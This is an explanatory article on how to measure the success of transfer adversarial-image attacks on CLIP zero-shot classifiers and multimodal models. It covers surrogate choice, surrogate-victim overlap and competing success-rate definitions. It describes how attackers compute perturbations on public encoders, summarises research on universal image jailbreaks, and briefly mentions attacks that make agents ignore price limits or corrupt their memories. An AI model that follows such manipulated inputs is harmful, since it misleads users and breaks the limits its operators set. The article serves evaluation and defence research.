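# Measuring how often adversarial images transfer to zero-shot classifiers and multimodal models

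## What a transfer attack is and what its success rate estimates

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it, while a person notices little or no change. Computing the alteration normally requires full access to the model, because it uses the model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. Companies that sell access to their models do not release these gradients, but an attacker can download a public model, compute the image on it, and submit that image to the commercial model. If the commercial model misreads the image too, the attack has transferred.

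Researchers summarise such trials with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed under a stated criterion. The same attack can have very different ASRs depending on the target model and the criterion.

### How the models turn an image into an answer

A vision encoder is a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. After training, images with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

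CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has a vision encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains that the task was to predict which caption goes with which image, without a fixed list of categories. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of true pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the same batch.

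This is why CLIP can work as a zero-shot classifier, one that sorts images into classes the user picks after training. The user writes a short description p(y) for each candidate label y, typically "A photo of a" followed by the label. In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), the predicted label for an image x is

ŷ = arg maxᵢ cos( f_img(x), f_text(p(yᵢ)) )

or, in words, the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph scores 0.27 against "A photo of a dog" and 0.24 against "A photo of a wolf". The label is dog, and a change to the pixels that shifts the two scores by a few hundredths makes it wolf. Had the user left wolf off the list, the same altered image might have kept its label.

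A multimodal model answers in free text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into a set of embeddings, a connecting module translates these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes an answer from them and the user's text. An attack on the image works by changing the vision encoder's output. If the altered embedding resembles that of a sports car, the language model will write fluently about a sports car, with no sign of the error in its answer.

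### The altered image and the attacker's position

Write x for the original image and δ for the change. The adversarial image is x + δ, and no pixel value may move by more than the perturbation budget ε:

|δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and papers usually quote ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 16/255, the limit Jia and colleagues use, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) use 8/255 in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use 12/255 in *X-Transfer Attacks*, but their task is harder because they compute a single δ that has to work on any image they add it to.

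An attacker wants x + δ to cause either any error or one particular error. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, defines both goals formally. For a classifier f and an image x whose true label is c(x), an untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), and a targeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose beforehand. With a thousand classes, 999 answers satisfy the untargeted definition and one satisfies the targeted definition, so the success rate for one goal is a poor guide to the rate for the other.

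Free text has no label to check, so Zhao and colleagues define an untargeted attack as one that produces a wrong caption or answer, and a targeted attack as one that produces text matching a chosen response. In one of their demonstrations, the multimodal model BLIP-2 correctly captions a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair. The target text is "A hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and after the perturbation BLIP-2 returns a caption about a pencil drawing of a small sports car. Whether that counts as a match is a matter of judgement, since the caption doesn't mention a Porsche.

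The surrogate is the model on which the attacker computes δ, and the victim is the model that receives the finished image. Huang and colleagues call the setting white-box, meaning that the attacker can inspect everything, if the victim is among the surrogates. The setting is black-box, and the result is evidence of transfer, only if the victim is not among them.

The term "black-box" covers more than one situation. Suya and colleagues separate attackers who can send the victim trial inputs and learn from its replies from those who get no such interaction before the final attempt. A transfer attack in the strict sense belongs with the second group. The distinction matters in practice because querying the victim can make an attack more effective. Zhao and colleagues measured how close the victim's answers came to the target text, using a similarity score from CLIP text encoders. For LLaVA,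 an open multimodal model, the score was 0.388 on unaltered images and only 0.400 after their better transfer attack, but it rose to 0.542 when they refined the same images by querying LLaVA. For another victim, UniDiffuser, transfer alone raised the score from 0.402 to 0.700.

A "black-box" attacker who makes no queries may still know something about the victim model. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods implicitly rely on information such as the victim's training dataset or number of classes, neither of which an attacker would know for an undocumented commercial service.

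### Why attackers compute on public CLIP encoders

Attackers use CLIP encoders as surrogates partly because the encoders are free to download in many sizes and from several developers, and because ordinary research hardware is enough to compute gradients through them. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) lists the default surrogates of five recent attacks. M-Attack and FOA each use three CLIP encoders, M-Attack-v2 uses four, and MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack each use three plus two models from outside the CLIP family.

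The better reason for choosing a surrogate is that it resembles the victim. Suya and colleagues note that transfer depends on how similar the two models are, at least near the boundaries between one answer and another. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which attacks the stored memories of AI agents, justifies using CLIP surrogates because the encoders behind such memories commonly share CLIP's training objective. Some victims even contain a CLIP encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both contain the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 contains a related one, EVA-CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL have vision encoders of other designs. With a closed commercial model, the attacker does not know which encoder is inside and is betting that it is similar to the surrogate.

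*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper on getting multimodal agents to ignore price limits, includes a small test of how much this similarity matters. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP (a close cousin of CLIP with a different training loss) and 39% on InternViT, the encoder family behind InternVL. The paper calls this a preliminary probe and rounds its values, so the order of the last three means little. The drop of at least 30 points from the reference encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, to the others is harder to dismiss. It also means that an attack has a success rate only for a particular combination of surrogates and victim.

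### A success rate as an estimate

In its simplest form, the ASR is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues instead define it as the drop in a task's score divided by the score on unaltered images, so a fall in classification accuracy from 80% to 20% gives an ASR of 75%. For captioning, the score measures agreement with reference captions, so the ASR isn't the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded. It can be negative, and they report an ASR of −0.9% for a weak earlier attack that slightly raised the captioning score. Zhao and colleagues mention a "surprisingly high success rate" in their abstract, but their main results are the similarity scores quoted above.

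Even a properly defined success rate describes only the images in the test. Readers usually want to use it to judge whether the attack would work on other images or whether one model is easier to fool than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when such conclusions are justified. Their running example is text jailbreaking, in which someone rewords a harmful request until a chatbot complies, and they write their formal definitions for prompts. They present the ideas as applicable to other kinds of adversarial testing, and applying them to images takes few changes.

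They borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number a study happens to produce, and the estimand, the unknown quantity that the number is supposed to approximate. The ASR is an estimate. Its estimand is an attack success probability, which has no definite value until someone writes down a threat model with these components:

- a success criterion s, which settles for any answer whether it counts, as an ideal adjudicator would decide it;
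- a distribution D of goals, from which the test cases are a sample;
- the conditions C, covering what the attacker knows, may do and can afford.

The attack success probability is then

α = P( s = 1 ) for a goal drawn from D, under conditions C

In jailbreaking, a goal is one harmful request, while in a targeted image attack it is a source image and the target the attacker wants the victim model to report. The attack success rate (ASR) counts goals met. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because an attacker may launch many attacks at a single goal, and the number of tries behind each success changes what the rate estimates.

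A study never observes s or D directly. It uses a judge, often a language model that scores the answers, in place of the criterion, and a finite set of images in place of the distribution. Either substitution can introduce errors, but so can the earlier step of defining an undesirable response. To take the paper's example, a study could define it as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that flawlessly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

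Their two-part condition for comparing success rates follows from this. The first part, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. In their example of a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. That is at least the right kind of evidence for preferring the new treatment. If the 65% referred to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the comparison would be invalid, and a larger sample would not fix it. A competent medical study would not make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues show that jailbreaking studies make an equivalent one.

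Published success rates for the same image attack can differ widely because papers define success differently. Jia and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeds against GPT-5.4 in 21.9% of cases. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reports 2.1% for the same attack on the same model. Both papers rate how well the victim's answer matches the target on a scale from 0 to 1, but Jia and colleagues count a score of 0.5 as success, while the other paper requires 0.8. The average score is 0.255 in both papers. The tests differ in other ways, probably including the surrogates, but with averages that close, most of the tenfold gap must come from the thresholds. Neither paper has made an error, because the two percentages estimate different probabilities.

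Measurement validity, the second part of the condition, requires each ASR to be a sound measurement of its own estimand. A judge that errs more often on one model's answers than on another's will make two equally vulnerable models look different. Running an identical procedure on both models does not fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an identical procedure is not strictly necessary either, since different languages may need different instruments to measure the same thing. Repeating a test unchanged also does not guarantee validity if the developer has trained on its contents in the meantime.

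If someone alters a photograph and a commercial model then describes something that isn't in it, that single example proves the weakness exists. Testers need to define an estimand only if they want to report how often the weakness occurs or rank models by it.

### A threat model for a captioning service

For example, an attacker might want a service that captions uploaded pictures to caption one picture as if it were another. The entries below describe such an attack and largely follow the experiments of Jia and colleagues. Changing any entry changes what the success rate estimates.

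| Choice to fix | Entry |
|---|---|
| Victim | Gemini 3.7 Flash, as available in August 2026 |
| Goals | 1,000 source photographs from a 2017 competition dataset, each with a target image drawn at random from the MSCOCO collection |
| Success criterion | The caption describes the main subject of the target image |
| Stand-in for the criterion | GPT-4o compares the victim's captions of the adversarial image and of the target image; a similarity score of 0.5 or more counts |
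| Instruction to the victim | "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words" |
| Budget | ε = 16/255, on images of 224 × 224 pixels |
| Attacker's resources | Five public surrogates, three of them CLIP encoders; no access to the victim's weights or gradients |
| Queries before the final image | None |
| Attempts | One adversarial image and one caption per goal |

The 81.2% result means that for 812 of the 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o rated the caption of the adversarial image at least half-way similar to the caption of the target. The same procedure gave 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and between 55.7% and 61.4% on three GPT-5.6 models. Chance resemblance between the paired photographs explains almost none of this, because the weakest rival attack scored 0.1% under the same scoring on an earlier set of six commercial models, where the new attack averaged 75.0%.

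The entry for queries needs qualifying. Jia and colleagues computed each image without querying the victim model, but they had already tuned three of the attack's settings on those six earlier commercial models, trying several values and keeping whichever succeeded most often. An attacker with only one attempt could not have done that. The tuning used 100 pairs, on which the attack averaged 85.5%, ten points above its result on the full 1,000.

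The difference probably arose because the 100 pairs were easier, not because of the tuning. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack ran with method-specific settings from their original papers, and they fell by the same amount, from 63.8% to 53.7% and from 69.0% to 58.9%. The choice of goals alone changed the success rate by about ten percentage points on the same six victims, with the same judge and budget.

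## Choosing surrogate models that do not overlap with the models attacked

Under the threat model for the captioning service, the attacker had five public surrogates and no access to the victim's weights. These assumptions contradict each other if the developer built the victim around one of the public encoders, because the attacker then already has the part of the victim that processes images.

An experiment on deepfake detectors, which label a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated, suggests how much overlap between surrogate and victim can raise the measured success rate. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated training images. They then altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, within a budget of 8/255, so that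 one detector would call them authentic, and tested them on all the others. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector used to compute the images. On the other 59 detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. When surrogate and victim overlap, the measured rate can fall anywhere between these averages and the rate on the surrogate itself.

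### Degrees of overlap

The table below lists the relations from closest to most distant, with a pair of real models for each. LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes large collections of captioned web images. Published attacks use its encoders as surrogates, but either of the two in the table could equally be a victim.

| Relation | Surrogate | Victim | Is the result black-box? |
|---|---|---|---|
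| Identical encoder weights | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | The original LLaVA (2023), which uses that encoder unchanged | No |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Detector fine-tuned on face swaps from an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 | Detector fine-tuned on re-enacted faces from the same starting point | No |
| Same model family | Encoder of InternVL3-1B | InternVL3-78B | Only if the two encoders have separate weights, as they do here |
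| Same architecture, other data | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION's ViT-B/32 | Yes, with the link stated |
| Shared training data | LAION's ViT-B/32 | LAION's ViT-g/14 | Yes, with the link stated |
| No known link | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell |

If the surrogate and the victim use an image encoder with identical weights, the attacker has exact gradients for the victim's encoder. An altered image then gets the same embedding in both models unless the victim resizes or crops it differently. This is a white-box attack on the encoder, even if the language model that receives its output is secret.

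Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights for a new task. Mamede and colleagues suggest that it does not erase the sensitivities the model acquired in pretraining, so pixel patterns that fool the parent model, or another model fine-tuned from it, may also fool the fine-tuned model. An attacker who has the parent's weights therefore knows too much about the victim for the attack to count as black-box.

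Models of different sizes in one developer's family often share training data and methods, but they may or may not share an encoder. The tester has to check, because the answer can move the pair up to the first row of the table or down to the fifth. For the pair in the table, the InternVL3 documentation lists an encoder with 300 million parameters for the 1B model and a much larger one, InternViT-6B, for the 78B model, so the two encoders cannot have the same weights.

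Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture can react alike to small pixel changes even after training on different images, and that networks with different architectures can pick up the same superficial cues from the same images. They did not test either mechanism, but they measured the effects of what detectors share by comparing pairs that were alike in the other recorded respects. Sharing the exact architecture raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points under AutoAttack and 13.5 under CW-EOT. Sharing the manipulated training images raised it by 3.2 points under AutoAttack and 19.0 under CW-EOT. Sharing the same kind of pretraining (either on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on face recognition) raised it by 9.4 and 21.3 points, respectively. Most of the pairs with the same kind of pretraining had different architectures and therefore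 different weights.

The order of the middle rows is partly a convention, because whether a shared architecture or shared data helps more depends on the attack, and the measurements come from binary detectors that were each trained only once. The distinction between shared and separately trained weights is firmer, so the black-box label should follow it.

A test with a shared encoder is still worth running, because a company that builds a product on a public encoder needs to know how exposed the product is to an attacker who downloads the same encoder. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, such a test has different conditions C, so it estimates a different probability and should be reported separately.

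### Keeping the victim out of the surrogate pool

Huang and colleagues drew their surrogates from pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders. They excluded their nine victim encoders from these pools, as well as any encoder that had been fine-tuned for use in one of their four victim multimodal models. The second exclusion is easy to forget, because you can rarely tell from a multimodal model's name which encoder it uses.

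They call the resulting setting strictly black-box, which is fair with respect to weights, but some training data still overlaps. One victim is a large encoder trained on the MetaCLIP dataset, and encoders trained on MetaCLIP data are among the surrogates that their attack selected most often. The average over all nine victims therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work against a model trained on private data.

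Mamede and colleagues report results with and without the closest surrogates. For each picture, they counted a success if at least one eligible surrogate had produced a version that fooled the victim. With all 59 other detectors eligible and both attacks allowed, the mean success rate was 96.4%. It fell to 64.5% under their "strict" protocol, which removed every surrogate that had the victim's network design or whose training data included all of the victim's manipulated images.

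Part of that fall comes from making fewer attempts. The strict rules leave 30 eligible surrogates for most victims instead of 59, so there are about half as many attempts at each picture. The smaller pool can't explain all of the fall, because under the same rules AutoAttack's rate fell from 91.9% to 29.7% while CW-EOT's fell only from 90.0% to 62.6%. This difference fits the earlier finding that AutoAttack depends more on a shared network design.

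Even the 64.5% success rate was measured with some overlap, because the strict protocol allows surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the victim, and that was the shared feature that helped CW-EOT most. The figure is also an upper bound for an attacker who gets no feedback, because that attacker could not tell which of the 60 or more versions of a picture would work. Publishing both numbers is still good practice, and few papers on multimodal models do it.

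### A surrogate from the victim's family

Several recent captioning attacks add the encoder of InternVL3-1B to their CLIP surrogates and then report results on other InternVL models. For example, *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPARK, a network trained to give existing attacks a better starting perturbation. For comparison, the paper also reports results for PRAF-Attack without SPARK, once with three surrogate encoders and once with five. The set of five includes InternVL3-1B's encoder, and InternVL3.5 8B is one of the victims.

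On InternVL3.5, moving from three encoders to five raised the success rate from 65.4% to 79.2%, a gain of 13.8 points. The five other open victims gained 10.4 points on average. The smaller set has OpenAI's ViT-B/16, LAION's ViT-B/32 and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The larger set drops LAION's ViT-B/32 and adds OpenAI's ViT-B/32, LAION's much bigger ViT-g/14 and the encoder from InternVL3-1B. It also needs about sixteen times as much computation per image. The extra 3.4 points on InternVL3.5 may therefore not come from its family link to InternVL3-1B, since any of the other changes could also have helped more on InternVL3.5 than on the other victims.

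The gains on the paper's other test images are inconclusive. ObjectNet, in the last row, is a separate collection of object photographs.

| Test images | Gain on InternVL3.5 8B | Gain on Gemma 4 12B | Mean gain on all five victims other than InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train SPARK | +13.8 | +10.8 | +10.4 |
| ImageNet, other classes | +13.5 | +13.9 | +10.2 |
| ObjectNet | +17.3 | +14.3 | +9.4 |

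InternVL3.5 gained more than the average each time. On the second set, however, Google's Gemma 4, which is not in the InternVL family, gained slightly more than InternVL3.5, so a gain of that size can have causes other than a shared model family. Shahgir and colleagues do not report how the encoders of InternVL3-1B and InternVL3.5 are related, so the pair belongs under "same model family" until someone checks.

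*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, which introduced PRAF-Attack, provides a cleaner comparison. To compare older attacks fairly with PRAF-Attack, it gave them two extra surrogates, InternVL3-1B's encoder and DINOv2, without removing any of their original ones. M-Attack's success rate rose by 23.0 points on InternVL3-78B, from 43.1% to 66.1%, and by 7.5 to 11.4 points on the five other open models attacked. Success rates also rose most on InternVL3-78B for FOA (19.0 points, against at most 13.0 on the other models) and M-Attack-v2 (10.9 points, against at most 4.6).

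That is better evidence of a family effect because the pattern holds for three attacks, but it isn't proof. DINOv2 was added at the same time, and InternVL3-78B had the lowest starting rate under all three attacks, so it had the most room to rise. M-Attack's smallest gain, 7.5 points, was on InternVL3.5-14B. If a link to InternVL3-1B helps against InternVL3-78B, the benefit does not obviously carry over to the next generation, which weakens the case for an overlap effect in the SPARK comparison.

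A high success rate on a related victim is even weaker evidence that overlap helped the attack. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an InternVL3 encoder as a surrogate and lists InternVL3-8B among its black-box victims. Its attack, MPCAttack, succeeded 88.7% of the time on InternVL3-8B and 32.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. M-Attack, which used only CLIP surrogates, already scored 68.1% and 17.3% on the same two models, so most of the gap was present without an InternVL surrogate. The success rate rose most from M-Attack to MPCAttack on GLM-4.1V, which is from a different family.

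A simple experiment to answer the question would run the attack twice on the same image pairs, first with all its surrogates and then with only the InternVL encoder replaced by an unrelated one of similar size. If the success rate falls further on InternVL victims than on the others, the difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the family link contributed. None of these three papers includes the second run.

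### Why a shared encoder did not help image jailbreaks

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found almost no transfer among more than 40 open multimodal models, even between models with the same encoder. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single images that make a model comply with many kinds of harmful requests. They computed each image by raising the probability that a model would give harmful answers to a list of requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were.

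Every image jailbroke the model used to compute it, but hardly any jailbroke another model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

The exceptions were nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models with the same CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the same language model and the same initial values in the connecting module, and trained three of them on additional data. An image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Transfer to later checkpoints of a single model was also partial and weakened with further training. After three passes through the training data, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Attacks failed completely on an otherwise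 identical model trained in two stages instead of one. Even an image computed on eight closely related models failed, although such images worked well on the other nearly identical models.

These results are compatible with captioning attacks that succeed 80% of the time, because the two attacks have different requirements. A captioning attack only has to give the image an embedding like that of some real picture, which every competent multimodal model has learned to describe. No ordinary photograph makes a model drop its refusals, so a jailbreak image probably has to exploit how a particular language model responds to unusual inputs, and that can differ between two models with the same encoder. The jailbreak image also has to work for many requests rather than produce a single description. This is only a plausible explanation, since Schaeffer and colleagues say they lack a clear understanding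 of the cause.

The tester therefore has to check for overlap in every part of the model that the attack's gradients passed through. For a captioning attack built only on vision encoders, comparing the encoders is enough. If the gradients also passed through a language model, the tester has to compare the language models and connecting modules as well. If jailbreaks fail to transfer to a model, that is no evidence that captioning attacks will fail too.

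### Surrogates that resemble the victim too little

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and choose surrogates so unlike the victim that the attack has little chance of succeeding. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) document a widespread case of this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Earlier evaluations had computed their attacks only on undefended surrogates, meaning models that had not been trained or modified to withstand adversarial images. Fenaux et al. tested nine untargeted attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models in all, some of them defended, and excluded their 18 surrogates from the victims.

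Using undefended surrogates made attacks on defended victims look weaker than they could be. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, defended victims misclassified 12.3% of unaltered images. The best attack computed on undefended surrogates raised this to 16.9%, an increase of 4.6 points. The best attack computed on a defended surrogate raised it to 29.5%, an increase of 17.2 points. The usual procedure had therefore understated the damage by a factor of 3.73. On ImageNet the factor was 2.15, or about four percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues derived the ImageNet figure from a game-theoretic model in which attacker and defender each choose their best mix of options, so it is less direct than a comparison of two runs.

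Defended surrogates don't work well against every victim. Against undefended CIFAR-10 victims, undefended surrogates added an average of 71 points of error across the nine attacks, while the best defended surrogate added 22. The match between surrogate and victim mattered, but the strength of the surrogate's defense made little consistent difference. A tester who doesn't know whether a victim is defended can therefore use a few surrogates of each kind. The two factors can't be assumed to apply to multimodal models, since these experiments involved only classifiers, but the same blind spot is possible there.

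The tester should exclude surrogates that share weights with the victim, so that the attack can accurately be called black-box. From the remaining models, the tester should choose the surrogates a competent attacker would choose, which are the ones most likely to resemble the victim. A low success rate from a poorly matched surrogate is very weak evidence of the victim's robustness. Among the deepfake detectors, CW-EOT attacks from a single surrogate succeeded 19.5% of the time on average, but for 62.6% of the pictures, at least one of the surrogates allowed under the strict protocol produced a successful version.

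### How to draw up an overlap table

An overlap table lists each victim model, its closest surrogate, and how the two are related. Making one takes an afternoon of reading model documentation, and it is best to do this before running the attack, when surrogates are still easy to change.

1. List every model that contributed to the image. This includes models used to train a generator. When Shahgir and colleagues start their five-encoder attack from SPARK, the result depends on six encoders, because SPARK's training involved LAION's ViT-B/32. It also includes helpers such as the InternVL3 model that writes descriptions of the source and target images in MPCAttack.
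2. For each victim, look up the encoder, the weights it started from and whether the developer trained it further. Record where the information came from and on what date.
3. Compare every surrogate with every victim and enter the closest relation that applies. Where the documentation leaves two possibilities open, enter the closer one and mark it as unconfirmed.
4. Note any victim on which someone tuned the attack's settings, as Jia and colleagues did with six commercial models. The weights may be unrelated, but the attack has still had practice on that victim.
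5. Report success rates for victims with shared or inherited weights separately, and leave them out of the black-box average. For unconfirmed family links, give the average with and without those victims.

Part of the table might look like this for PRAF-Attack, whose five surrogates are OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, LAION's ViT-g/14, DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B. The success rates come from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*.

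| Victim | Victim's encoder | Closest surrogate | Relation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | CLIP ViT-L/14, trained further | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 | Same family, separate weights | 88.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | InternViT-6B | InternVL3-1B's encoder | Same family, separate weights | 86.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | InternVL3.5 encoder | InternVL3-1B's encoder | Same family, shared weights not ruled out | 89.5% |
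| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | Cannot be determined | No known link | 60.8% |
| Claude 4.7 | Undisclosed | Cannot be determined | No known link | 76.5% |

The attackers used smaller CLIP encoders from OpenAI as surrogates rather than ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA-1.6's developers started from and trained further. The surrogates' weights are therefore separate from LLaVA-1.6's, and the black-box label is defensible. If the attackers had used ViT-L/14, LLaVA-1.6 would have counted as a fine-tuned descendant of a surrogate.

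For a closed model, an accurate entry is "encoder undisclosed, no known link to the surrogates", with the date of the check, because only the developer knows whether there is an overlap. Neither the company's name nor the attack's success rate is a reliable basis for guessing the encoder. OpenAI made two of PRAF-Attack's surrogates, but of the six commercial models attacked in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 92.5%, and its GPT-5.4 had the lowest.

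## Counting success against zero-shot classifiers

A zero-shot classifier picks one label from a known list, so its answer needs no interpretation. Papers still measure an attack's success in different ways, and a single run can give 80% by one measure and 3% by another.

### Four measures of one attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester shows a victim 1,000 images before and after an attack. The victim labels 700 correctly before and 200 after. Of the 700, 520 become wrong and 180 stay right. Of the other 300, 20 become right, which brings the total correct after the attack to 200. The victim assigns the attacker's chosen class to 30 of the adversarial images.

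| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on adversarial images | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Accuracy drop | 70% − 20% | 50 points |
| Flip rate: share of initially correct images that become wrong | 520 / 700 | 74% |
| Targeted rate: share assigned the attacker's class | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |

The error rate includes 280 images that the victim model misclassified even before the attack. The accuracy drop excludes these, but it subtracts the 20 images that the attack accidentally corrected from the 520 new errors. The flip rate covers only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

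The ASR that Huang and colleagues use, the drop relative to clean accuracy, is a fifth measure. Here it is 50/70, or 71%. It looks like a flip rate because the denominator is the same, but it does not follow individual images. The two are related by

flip rate = relative drop + (images corrected / images initially correct)

so the relative drop can never exceed the flip rate. The gap is three points here. It matters more for weak attacks: if 30 images became wrong and 30 others became right, the relative drop would be zero and the flip rate 4%.

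All of these measures are in use. *XSPA* (2026), whose attack alters only pixels on a thin X across the picture, reports accuracy under attack and the change from clean accuracy. Under attack, the four CLIP-style encoders it tests have accuracies between 30.0% and 63.7%. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses a version of the flip rate for image-text retrieval, where a model searches a collection for the text that belongs to an image or the reverse. An attack succeeds if a match that was originally correct no longer ranks among the top k results.

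A paper can report how many images the classifier labeled correctly both before and after the attack, only before, only after, and neither time. If it also reports how many images the classifier assigned to the attacker's target class before and after the attack, readers can calculate all five measures.

### The victim's clean accuracy

Suppose an attack makes a victim misclassify exactly three quarters of the images it gets right and corrects none of its mistakes. A victim with 90% clean accuracy then gets 22.5% of images right, so its error rate is 77.5% and its accuracy drops by 67.5 points. A victim with 60% clean accuracy gets 15% right, so its error rate is 85% and its accuracy drops by 45 points. The second victim looks more vulnerable by error rate and less vulnerable by accuracy drop, although the attack worked equally well on both. The flip rate and the relative drop are 75% for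 both victims.

Readers cannot interpret an error rate on adversarial images without the error rate on clean images. This problem is common with zero-shot classifiers because their clean accuracy varies a great deal between encoders and datasets.

### The list of labels

Write s_y for the similarity between an image and the description of its correct class, and s_j for its similarity to each other description on the list. The classifier is right as long as the margin

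m = s_y − max s_j (over all j other than y)

is positive, and an untargeted attack has to push it below zero. Adding a label to the list can lower the margin but never raise it. For a fixed set of adversarial images, a longer list can therefore only increase the error rate. The flip rate usually increases too, but not always, because the longer list also removes some images from the initially correct group. For a targeted attack the effect is the opposite, since the attacker's class has to beat every other label.

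The similarity of the labels matters as much as their number. If the labels are dog, ship, truck and seven other distinct things, the attack has to make a husky look like something other than a dog. ImageNet's thousand classes include 130 kinds of canine, so the attack only has to make the husky look slightly more like a malamute.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how often successes are of this kind. They collected 289,244 adversarial images that transferred from one of seven trained classifiers to another, starting from 19,025 images that all seven labelled correctly. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the victim's five most likely labels for the unaltered picture. Of the successes on pictures of canines, 84.6% ended in another canine class, compared with about 13% expected if the wrong labels had been spread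 evenly over the other 999 classes. For cats and their relatives, which have only 13 classes, the share was 51.3%, against an expected 1.2%.

If the scorer had merged all canine classes into one, only about 15% of the successes on canine pictures would have remained. Whether the others should count depends on what the classifier is for. Confusing two breeds does no harm in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but confusing two similar mushrooms could do a lot of harm in an app that tells people which ones are edible. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast a confusion between two brown dogs with a misread road sign that causes an accident, but they don't settle the question. A tester can report both a fine-grained and a merged success rate with little extra work, because ImageNet's classes already belong to a published hierarchy.

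The hierarchy does not solve the problem for every dataset. Someone has to decide which confusions are harmless, and should do so before seeing which labels the attack produces.

### The wording of the class descriptions

Rewording a class description changes its embedding, which moves the boundary between classes. Suppose an adversarial picture of a dog scores 0.25 against "A photo of a dog" and 0.26 against "A photo of a wolf", so the attack succeeds. If the dog description is changed to "A photo of a dog, a type of pet" and the score rises to 0.27, the attack fails on the same image. The paper that introduced CLIP reported that better wording, combined with averaging over many sentences per class, raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five percentage points. When class descriptions are carelessly worded, an attack's measured success rate is partly a result of that wording.

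Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on synonyms in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses a CLIP model as the surrogate and needs the names of the victim's classes. When they gave it inexact names, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", its success rate fell by about five points at most, and on one family of classifiers it rose by more than two. But they reworded only the attacker's labels, and their victims were ordinary classifiers, which don't use text descriptions. The result suggests that CLIP tolerates synonyms fairly well, but not that the attack's success rate against a zero-shot classifier would be equally stable if that classifier's labels were reworded.

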